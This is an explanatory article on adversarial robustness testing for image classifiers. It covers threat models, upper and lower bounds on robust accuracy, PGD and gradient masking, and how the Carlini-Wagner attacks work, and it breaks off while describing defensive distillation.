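# The Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack as standard tests of adversarial robustness

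## Robust accuracy and how attacks estimate it

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for a person to see can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. A classifier is adversarially robust to the extent that no such change exists. Researchers usually can't establish this directly, so they attack the classifier and count how often the attack fails. Two attacks became standard tests. The first, which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2016, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The second, AutoAttack, dates from 2020 and runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. Both estimate a quantity called robust accuracy, which they can overestimate but not underestimate.

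### Logits, norms and threat models

A neural network for classification receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each greyscale pixel or three for each colour pixel. Its last layer puts out one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁, …, zₘ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so this is also the class with the largest logit, and an attack can work on the logits without using the probabilities.

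Saying that an image is "slightly changed" requires a way to measure the change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use three measures, which are still the common ones. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. The three can give quite different results for the same change. If one greyscale pixel goes from black to white, all three equal 1. If every value in a 32×32 colour image is brightened by 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, L∞ is only about 0.03, while L2 is about 1.7 and L0 is 1,024. Carlini and Wagner did not think any of the three matches human perception perfectly.

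Anyone claiming robustness also has to state what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong answer, while a targeted attack tries to cause one particular wrong answer. Targeted attacks are harder, and one that succeeds also counts as a successful untargeted attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that most authors pick the version that makes their own result stronger, so papers that propose attacks run targeted ones and papers that propose defences run untargeted ones. There can be a better reason to choose a targeted attack, which is that an untargeted one may achieve little when many classes are similar. On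 ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, it may only change the predicted label from German shepherd to Doberman.

An attacker's capabilities are usually specified as a norm and a perturbation size ε, the largest change the attacker may make. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets ε to 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and to 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These values come from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. An attack has to stay within the limit. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example of size 3 may be worth knowing about, but it does not refute the claim.

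A white-box attacker has access to the network's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Evaluations of defences normally assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret.

With a threat model in hand, robust accuracy has an exact definition. For a classifier f, it is the share of test images x, with correct label y, for which

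f(x + δ) = y for every allowed change δ, that is, every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

At ε = 0 this is just ordinary accuracy on unchanged images, or clean accuracy.

### Why there are only bounds

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the model must be correct for every allowed change to an input. Testing random changes can easily miss rare failures that an adversary would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

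Exact methods do exist. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on their input when it is positive (on) and output zero otherwise (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, and a standard solver can quickly decide whether an adversarial example exists. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, and in the worst case a solver has to check them all, as *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains. For 300 units that is about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Reluplex, a solver from the same group, avoids many of them. Still, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that it can take a few hours to check one input on a network with 300 hidden neurons.

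Better programming is unlikely to remove the obstacle altogether, because the problem is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known method solves all of those problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proofs for neural networks. They also showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is easy for networks with only one neuron per layer, but nobody uses such networks to classify photographs. Approximating the answer is also hard. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest adversarial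 change, where n is the number of neurons and the change is measured in the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. These are all worst-case results, so the problem may be manageable for a particular small network, but it is not for the large networks that people want to evaluate.

Checking a proposed adversarial example, however, takes one pass through the network and one measurement of distance. This makes attacks useful, but it also makes their evidence one-sided. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, while a failed one may mean either that none exists or that the attack missed it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) similarly argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender must show that no attack can work.

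The share of images that survive an attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, but it doesn't show how loose the bound is. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) notes that a high score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Sometimes an overestimate can be identified by logic alone. A 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ size of 0.7, measured with a one-step attack. But *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%.

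Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Weng and colleagues, for instance, enclose each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative between two straight lines and carry the resulting bounds through the network layer by layer. If the correct class's logit remains the highest even in the worst case these bounds allow, no adversarial example exists within ε, and the image is certified. An uncertified image may still be robust, because the bounds can include outputs that the network cannot produce. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) therefore places the true robust accuracy between the share of images that are certified and the share that survives an attack. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of their ranking because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

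### Following the gradient

Most white-box attacks use gradients, as network training does, but change the image instead of the weights. The gradients are computed from a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y for image x. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases.

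Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attack moves every value in the image by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible L∞ attack, because each value would contribute separately and as much as it could. For an image with n values, if the loss changes with them at an average rate of m, the total increase would be ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so individually unnoticeable changes of 8/255 add up to about 96·m. Random noise of the same size barely changes the loss because its effects mostly cancel. The attack is exact for logistic regression, which is a linear model, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate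 of a classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are not linear, and over a distance of ε the gradient at the starting point can become a poor guide. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one. In the L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used, the attack starts from a random point within the allowed region and repeats

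xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Proj returns the image to the allowed region. In L∞ that just means clipping. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and for simplicity start at the original image. Four upward steps bring the value to 108. A fifth would make it 110, and the projection puts it back to 108. If the gradient changes sign along the way, because other pixels have moved in the meantime, the value comes down again, which a one-step attack can never do. (For L2, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε whenever it has grown longer.) An evaluator can also restart the whole procedure from new random points and keep any success.

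Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks, one for MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits) and one for CIFAR-10. They increased the effort put into the attacks while keeping the networks the same.

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One gradient sign step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
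| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

The one-step attack alone would have put the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 56.1%, more than ten points too high. The lowest figure in each column is the best available upper bound, and a better attack might lower it further. Mądry and colleagues thought that other attacks, at least those that rely on gradients, would not lower it much. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where PGD does not reach.

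Both networks in the table had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples generated during the training itself. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as two nested searches. The inner search looks for the allowed change to each training image that maximises the loss, and the outer search looks for the weights that minimise the loss on the changed images. PGD does the inner search, and the quality of that search affects how robust the network becomes. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on one-step examples and cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they measured this with the same one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way have no resistance to PGD at large ε.

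### When the gradient is useless

If a model's gradients give no useful direction, an attack that follows them fails even when adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a very simple example, in which a staircase function in front of an undefended network rounds every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files contain only such multiples, so the network's outputs on them do not change. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient and its sign are zero and PGD stays at its random starting point. The measured robust accuracy is therefore close to the clean accuracy.

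The network is as fragile as before. An attacker can compute a gradient sign step of 8/255 on the network without the staircase. The resulting image still consists of multiples of 1/255, so the staircase does not change it, and the "defended" network makes the same mistake as the undefended one. Goodfellow devised the example against CLEVER, a score meant to estimate how large a change a network can withstand, but it defeats gradient attacks in the same way.

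Gradient masking is harder to spot in real cases, and it can arise unintentionally. An attacker can get around it without the target's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training a substitute network to imitate the target, then using adversarial examples made for the substitute against the target. One defended model misclassified up to 71.25% of the examples made this way. Athalye and colleagues recommend checking whether black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does better, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

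### From smallest distances to robust accuracy

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. The evaluator chooses ε, and for each image the attack either finds an error within that size or does not. A minimum-distance attack asks instead how small a change can be and still cause an error. The Carlini-Wagner attack is of this kind, with an objective that weighs the size of the change against progress towards a wrong answer. Its result for each image x is a distance d(x), and Scionis and colleagues give the conversion:

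robust accuracy at ε ≈ share of test images with d(x) > ε

The distance found is never smaller than the true minimum, so this too is an upper bound. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, stress that a single run gives robust accuracy at every ε, whereas PGD needs a new run for each value. They also found that attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest distance.

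Suppose a minimum-distance attack on ten test images returns these invented L∞ distances, in units of 1/255:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance found | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 | 20 |

The classifier gets image 1 wrong without any change, so the smallest harmful change is zero. Papers differ on whether to call such an image an adversarial example, but for robust accuracy it counts as an error at every ε. At ε = 8/255, only images 7, 8, 9 and 10 have distances above the limit, so the estimate is 40%. Image 6 fails because a change of exactly 8/255 is allowed. The same list gives 70% at ε = 4/255 and 90%, the clean accuracy, at ε = 0. A PGD run at 8/255 that broke the same six images would also give 40%, but it would not show that image 6 had only just failed. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues,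 2024) describes the mean and median distances as the usual way to report minimum-distance attacks. Here they are 7.9/255 and 7.5/255, and the 40% can't be calculated from them.

Suppose a stronger attack reduces the smallest adversarial perturbation found for image 7 from 9/255 to 6/255, and for image 9 from 14/255 to 10/255. Image 7 now falls within the limit of 8/255, which lowers the estimated robust accuracy to 30%. The change to image 9 doesn't affect the estimate at this ε, although it would at 12/255. Suppose also that a certification method proves that images 8 and 10 have no adversarial example within 8/255 but is inconclusive for image 9. The true robust accuracy on these ten images is then either 20% or 30%, depending on whether image 9 has an adversarial example within the limit.

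## How the Carlini-Wagner attack works

Carlini and Wagner designed three attacks, one each for L2, L0 and L∞. The L2 attack matters most, because the L0 attack runs it repeatedly and the L∞ attack reuses most of its components. Each attack takes an image x and a target class t, and searches for the smallest change that makes the network predict t. Robust accuracy depends on the distance to the nearest wrong class, so an evaluator can run the attack against every wrong class and keep the closest result, which takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this the best case. In their average case the target is a random wrong class, and in their worst case it is the wrong class that is hardest to reach.

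### From a constraint to a penalty

The problem the L2 attack tries to solve is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that C(x + δ) = t and every value in x + δ lies between 0 and 1,

where C(x + δ) is the class the network predicts. Gradient descent can't work with the condition C(x + δ) = t directly. As the image changes, the predicted class stays the same for a while and then jumps, so it has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that changes gradually and is zero or less when the network predicts t. They then add f to the quantity being minimised:

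minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value in x + δ between 0 and 1.

The constant c sets how much reaching the target counts relative to staying close to the original image. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar weighted sum in 2013, with cross-entropy as the second term. Carlini and Wagner's main change was to that term.

A one-dimensional example shows what c does. Say the image can move in only one direction, and f starts at 2 and falls by 4 for each unit of distance d until it reaches zero. The smallest change that reaches the target is then d = 0.5. The attack minimises

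d² + c · max(2 − 4d, 0).

At c = 0.1 the minimum is at d = 0.2, where f is still 1.2, so the attack fails. At c = 0.25 the minimum is at d = 0.5, and it stays there for every larger c, because f is flat beyond that point and moving further only increases the distance term. Any large c therefore works in this example, but on real networks a large c leads to worse results, so the attack has to search for a suitable value.

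### The logit margin and the confidence parameter

The function that Carlini and Wagner settled on is a margin loss, computed from the logits Z of the changed image x′:

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z_t , −κ )

The inner maximum picks out the target's strongest rival. Subtracting the target's logit gives the amount by which the rival leads, which is negative once the target is ahead. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, where κ is a number the evaluator chooses, zero or higher. Here are some values for a network with three classes and class 2 as the target:

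| Logits | Rival's lead over class 2 | f at κ = 0 | f at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 5, 1) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| (1, 6, 0) | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| (0, 8, 1) | −7 | 0 | −5 |

With logits (3, 5, 1), the network already predicts class 2. At κ = 0, f is at its minimum, so increasing class 2's lead doesn't lower it further. Only the distance term still has a nonzero gradient, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original until class 2 is barely ahead. At κ = 5, f can fall by another 3, so the search continues until class 2 leads by 5. The network then assigns class 2 about 148 times (e⁵) the probability of the next most likely class.

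The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the parameter κ, usually called the confidence, as the margin between logits that an attack needs to succeed. *l2 attack*, an adapted copy of Carlini's code, also uses κ in its test for success. The code subtracts κ from the target's logit and checks whether the target still has the highest score. If the target is the second class and κ = 5, the logits (3, 5, 1) become (3, 0, 1), so the code doesn't count the image as a success even though the network misclassifies it. An evaluator who wants the smallest distance should leave κ at zero, since a higher value generally gives larger distances and makes the network look more robust than it is.

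Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to measure distances, and raised it only to make adversarial examples that also fool other networks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that with κ = 0, a slight further change may undo the misclassification. Another small, technical problem is that f = 0 allows an exact tie between the target and its rival. Carlini's published code for the L0 attack, *l0_attack.py* (2016), avoids this by requiring a lead of about 0.01.

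An untargeted version needs only a small change to the formula. *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, uses

max( Z_y − max{Zᵢ : i ≠ y} , −κ ),

where y is the correct class. This reaches its floor as soon as any wrong class leads by κ, so one run per image is enough. Carlini and Wagner regard untargeted attacks as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target. One reason may be that the wrong class with the highest logit at the start isn't always the one that takes the smallest change to reach.

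### Keeping pixel values valid

The remaining condition is that every value in the changed image must lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner satisfy it with a change of variables. Instead of adjusting the pixel values themselves, the attack adjusts a new variable w for each one and computes

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1, so x′ᵢ stays between 0 and 1 whatever w is. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to w ≈ 1.10. If the attack raises w to 2, the pixel value becomes about 0.982, and at w = 5 it is about 0.99995. Putting this into the weighted sum gives the L2 attack in full:

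minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

No finite w gives a pixel value of exactly 0 (black) or 1 (white), so the code in *l2 attack* shrinks the image's range very slightly before converting it. This puts black pixels at w ≈ −7.60, where the tanh curve is almost flat and a small change in w moves the pixel value by only about half a millionth as much. Brightening a black pixel to 0.1 means raising w to about −1.10, which takes roughly several hundred steps at the learning rate of 0.01 in Carlini's L0 code. MNIST images are mostly black, so this may be one reason the attack needs many iterations.

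Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh method with two alternatives. The first takes an ordinary gradient step and then clips any value outside the range, as PGD does. They expected this to work poorly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image without the optimiser accounting for it. The second lets the variables leave the range but clips them inside f, so that the network only receives valid images. However, a value can then drift far above 1, where small changes to it have no effect on the clipped image. Its gradient through f is then zero, so f gives the attack no signal to reduce the value, even if doing so would help.

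In the experiments, tanh worked about as well as clipping after each step and clearly better than clipping inside f. With the logit margin and a random target on MNIST, the average L2 distance (lower is better) was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f.

### The optimiser and the search for c

The attack minimises its objective with Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and divides each variable's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. This helps at the flat ends of the tanh curve, where gradients are tiny. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which found equally good solutions but took much longer.

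Carlini and Wagner tested values of c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1, the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1, it always succeeded, but the adversarial examples were further from the original images. According to them, a large c makes the first steps too greedy, so the attack moves in whichever direction lowers f most easily, nearly ignores the distance, and settles on a poor solution. They concluded that it is often best to use the smallest c that works. The distance found this way was within 5% of the distance at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

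The smallest working c differs from image to image, so the attack looks for it with a modified binary search, trying a smaller c after a success and a larger one after a failure. The *l2 attack* code starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 10¹⁰. Halving that interval 20 times would still leave a range almost 10,000 wide, so the search first increases c by large factors until the attack succeeds once, and then starts halving. The attack keeps the closest adversarial example it has found at any c.

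When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they used 20 search steps with 10,000 Adam iterations each, or 200,000 iterations for one image and one target. Each iteration needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Many of these iterations were a precaution, since 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 iterations. Carlini (2016) explains in *nn robust attacks*, the notes that accompany the published code, that adjusting each setting in one direction makes the attack stronger and adjusting it in the other makes the attack faster.

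People who use the attack often save computation by fixing c instead of searching for it. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* suggests doing this, and *Torchattacks* has the user set c. This is risky in an evaluation because if c is too small, the attack stops short of the boundary on images that do have adversarial examples nearby, and an evaluator who doesn't check will count those failures as robustness.

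*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) calls the Carlini-Wagner attack the state of the art for small L2 changes, but says that it takes too many iterations to be practical for adversarial training. Later minimum-distance attacks avoid the outer search. One that Scionis and colleagues built in 2026 adjusts the permitted size of the change as it runs, reducing it after a success and increasing it otherwise. They allowed each run 1,000 forward and backward passes in total, compared with 400,000 for a full Carlini-Wagner search. Their pool of seven minimum-distance attacks does not include Carlini-Wagner.

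### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the objective worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the L2 attack can start from several random points near the original image. It draws them uniformly from a ball around the image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. The ball shrinks as the attack finds closer examples, so later starts fall in the region where an improvement is still possible. Carlini and Wagner found that multiple starts reduced the distance by 12% on average. The average gap between a single run and the true minimum is at least that large, because even the best of several runs may not reach the minimum.

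The last step rounds the pixel values, which the attack treats as continuous, to the whole numbers from 0 to 255 that an ordinary image file stores. If the attack moves a pixel from 100 to 100.3, rounding puts it back at 100. At κ = 0 the target class is barely ahead, so losing many such small changes can restore the correct answer. When this happens, the attack searches among images with whole-number values, changing one value at a time until the network predicts the target again. Carlini and Wagner report that this repair never failed, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

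Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which makes little difference when the changes are large. A fast gradient sign step of 0.1, for example, moves each pixel value by about 25 levels. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, however, could make an ImageNet network predict any chosen class by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level.

### Why the logit margin won

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after testing seven versions of f with each of the three ways of keeping pixels in range, using 1,000 random instances per combination. The table gives the average L2 distance on MNIST for a random target class, with the attack success rate in brackets. The versions of f ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10.

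| Objective | tanh | Clipping inside f | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target, plus a constant | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f₂: rival's lead in probability, or 0 if negative | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f₃: smoothed version of f₂ | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f₄: 0.5 minus the target's probability, or 0 if negative | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
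| f₅: another logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| f₆: rival's lead in logits, or 0 if negative | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f₇: smoothed version of f₆ | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

(The published formula for f₅ contains a mistake: it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.)

The best function, f₆, is the margin loss with κ = 0. Its average with tanh is 3.47, higher than the 3.22 for f₂, but the averages include only successful attacks, and f₂ failed in 56% of cases, probably the harder ones. The effect is even stronger in the worst case, where f₂ averages 2.93 with an 18% success rate and f₆ averages 6.03 with a 100% success rate.

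The most informative comparison is between f₂ and f₆, which apply the same formula to probabilities and logits respectively. Switching to logits raised the success rate from 44% to 100%. Smoothing the formula made almost no difference in either version.

Carlini and Wagner report a threefold gap in quality between the best and worst objectives. In the best case, for example, the average distance with tanh was 5.01 for f₄ and 1.94 for f₆, and with clipping after each step it was 7.53 and 1.95. Their results don't support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst objective. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and with tanh its distances were only 25% to 29% larger than those of f₆. The objectives that did badly were f₂, f₃ and f₄, which all use probabilities without taking a logarithm.

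Probabilities are hard to optimize because softmax makes them almost flat far from the boundary between two classes. If the target's logit is 14 below its rival's, the target's probability is about 0.0000008. Raising the target's logit by 1 increases its probability to about 0.0000023, so f₄ falls by less than two millionths, while f₆ falls from 14 to 13.

For f₄ to have any influence at the start, c must therefore be very large. When Carlini and Wagner tried constants between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, the average constant for f₄ was a million. But near the boundary the probability changes about 300,000 times as fast as it did at the start, so with c still at a million, the distance term has little effect. The attack then becomes greedy, which leads to poor solutions. A smaller c would avoid this, but the image would then never leave its starting point.

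The logit margin doesn't have this problem, because its slope stays roughly constant between the original image and the adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner checked this by moving in a straight line from one to the other for the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. A c that balances the two terms at the start therefore still balances them near the boundary. The right value of c does depend on the overall scale of the logits, a weakness that AutoAttack later addressed.

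Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for cross-entropy. They report that its gradient averages 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so no single c suits the whole descent. This explanation fits f₄ better than it fits cross-entropy in its usual form, −log p_t, because the logarithm largely cancels the flattening. The slope of −log p_t with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − p_t), which is close to −1 when p_t is small. That would explain why cross-entropy never failed.

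Cross-entropy causes problems later in the descent. When the target and one rival each have a probability of one half, its slope has dropped to half of what it was, but the loss keeps falling as the target becomes more probable, even after the network has changed its answer. The image stops short of the boundary if c is too small and goes well past it if c is too large. Carlini and Wagner mention that gradient descent on cross-entropy finds examples that are very strong but also very distant. A separate search for c on each image can correct some of this, which may be why cross-entropy does only moderately worse in their results. The exact value of c matters less with f₆, which is flat once the target is ahead.

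An evaluator can accidentally lose the advantage of logits by giving the attack a model whose last layer is softmax. The formula for f₆ then becomes the one for f₂. Carlini's L0 code checks for this mistake and stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, unless the user has turned off the check.

### The L0 attack

The L0 distance counts changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. Changing an already altered pixel a little more leaves the count the same, and altering a new one raises it by one. Carlini and Wagner instead use the L2 attack to find the pixels that matter least, and remove them one after another from the set of pixels the attack may change.

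At first the attack may change every pixel. Each round then has three steps:

1. Run the L2 attack, restricted to the pixels that may still change. If it fails, stop and return the last adversarial example found.
2. For each of those pixels, multiply the size of its change by the size of the gradient of f at that pixel. The result estimates how much the pixel contributes to the misclassification.
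3. Take the pixel with the smallest product, return it to its original value and freeze it there for good.

The product of a pixel's change and its gradient is a better guide to which pixel to freeze than the size of the change alone. For example, if three pixels have changes of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05 and gradients of 0.1, 2 and 3, the products are 0.04, 0.60 and 0.15. The attack freezes the first pixel, although it changed the most, because the network is hardly sensitive to it. If the attack went by size alone, it would freeze the third pixel, which contributes more. When Carlini and Wagner tried that simpler rule, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

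The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, an earlier L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues, instead starts with no changed pixels and changes more until the network makes the desired mistake. Carlini and Wagner argue that it is easier to remove pixels from the changed set, because an attacker can see from a complete adversarial example which changes contribute little, whereas adding pixels requires guessing which will be useful later.

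Running a full L2 attack for every frozen pixel would be slow, so each round starts from the previous round's solution instead of the original image. Freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. The search for c is also simpler, starting with a very small value, 10⁻⁴ in the paper, and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds or c passes a fixed limit. Carlini's code also keeps the c that worked in one round as the starting value for the next, and it can freeze several pixels at once. For example, if 400 pixels still differ from the original, it freezes at most six in a round, and fewer if it reaches one that contributes noticeably.

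On a colour image, the attack freezes a pixel's three colour values together. A frozen pixel stays frozen, even if changing it would have been useful in combination with the pixels left at the end. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe the final set of pixels as minimal but possibly not minimum, because the attack couldn't remove another pixel from it but a different, smaller set might exist.

### The L∞ attack

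For L∞, the obvious approach is to keep the weighted sum and replace the L2 term with the largest change:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

Carlini and Wagner tried using gradient descent to minimize the L∞ distance plus the misclassification term f, and got very poor results. The L∞ term depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for all the others. Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49. The L∞ term reduces only the first change, while f may increase the second. After a step, the changes might be 0.48 and 0.51. The L∞ term then applies only to the second pixel, and the next step may return the changes to about 0.50 and 0.49. The attack can alternate like this almost indefinitely without reducing the maximum.

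Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

With τ = 0.45, the two pixels in the example receive penalties of 0.05 and 0.04, and gradient descent shrinks both changes at once. Changes smaller than τ receive no penalty, which suits L∞ because L∞ measures only the largest change.

The threshold τ starts at 1, where it has no effect because no pixel value can change by more than 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Getting from 1 to 8/255 takes 33 reductions. Because τ falls in steps of 10%, the attack may stop at a distance up to about a tenth larger than it could have reached with finer steps. As in the L0 version, the attack starts with a low c and doubles it after each failure.

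The L∞ version compares less well with newer attacks than the other versions do. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close its changes to the images came to the smallest that any attack had found. A score of 100% means that an attack matched the smallest change on every image. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack scored 62.5%, among the lowest of the L∞ attacks, while the best scored 97.6%. It also found no adversarial example for about 14% of images, although the comparison did not limit the size of the change. The L2 version was in neither the top five nor the bottom five.

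These scores partly reflect the rules of the comparison. Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image. To stay within that limit, they had to shorten both the descent and the search for c in the Carlini-Wagner attack, because most implementations use 10,000 iterations for each value of c by default. They also found that some implementations reach the limit sooner because they compute the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one. The attack might well score higher without the limit, but other attacks found smaller changes within the same 2,000 passes.

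## The Carlini-Wagner attack as a standard test

When Carlini and Wagner developed their attacks in 2016, the most promising defence against adversarial examples was defensive distillation, a training method that works on any ordinary feed-forward network. Papernot and colleagues, who invented it, had reported that it cut the success rate of their own attack from about 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded against it on every image tested, which did much to establish them as the test that new defences should face.

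### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large "teacher" network assigns probabilities to the training images, and a smaller network learns from those probabilities instead of the plain labels. The probabilities carry information that the labels lack. If the teacher gives an image an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1, for example, the smaller network can learn that this 7 looks a bit like a 1.

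Defensive distillation keeps both networks the same size and adds a temperature T to the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₘ/T))

T = 1 gives the usual softmax, and a higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together. The method has four steps:

1. Train the teacher with the softmax at a high temperature. The strongest version uses T = 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities.
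3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network to classify new images, with the temperature set back to 1.

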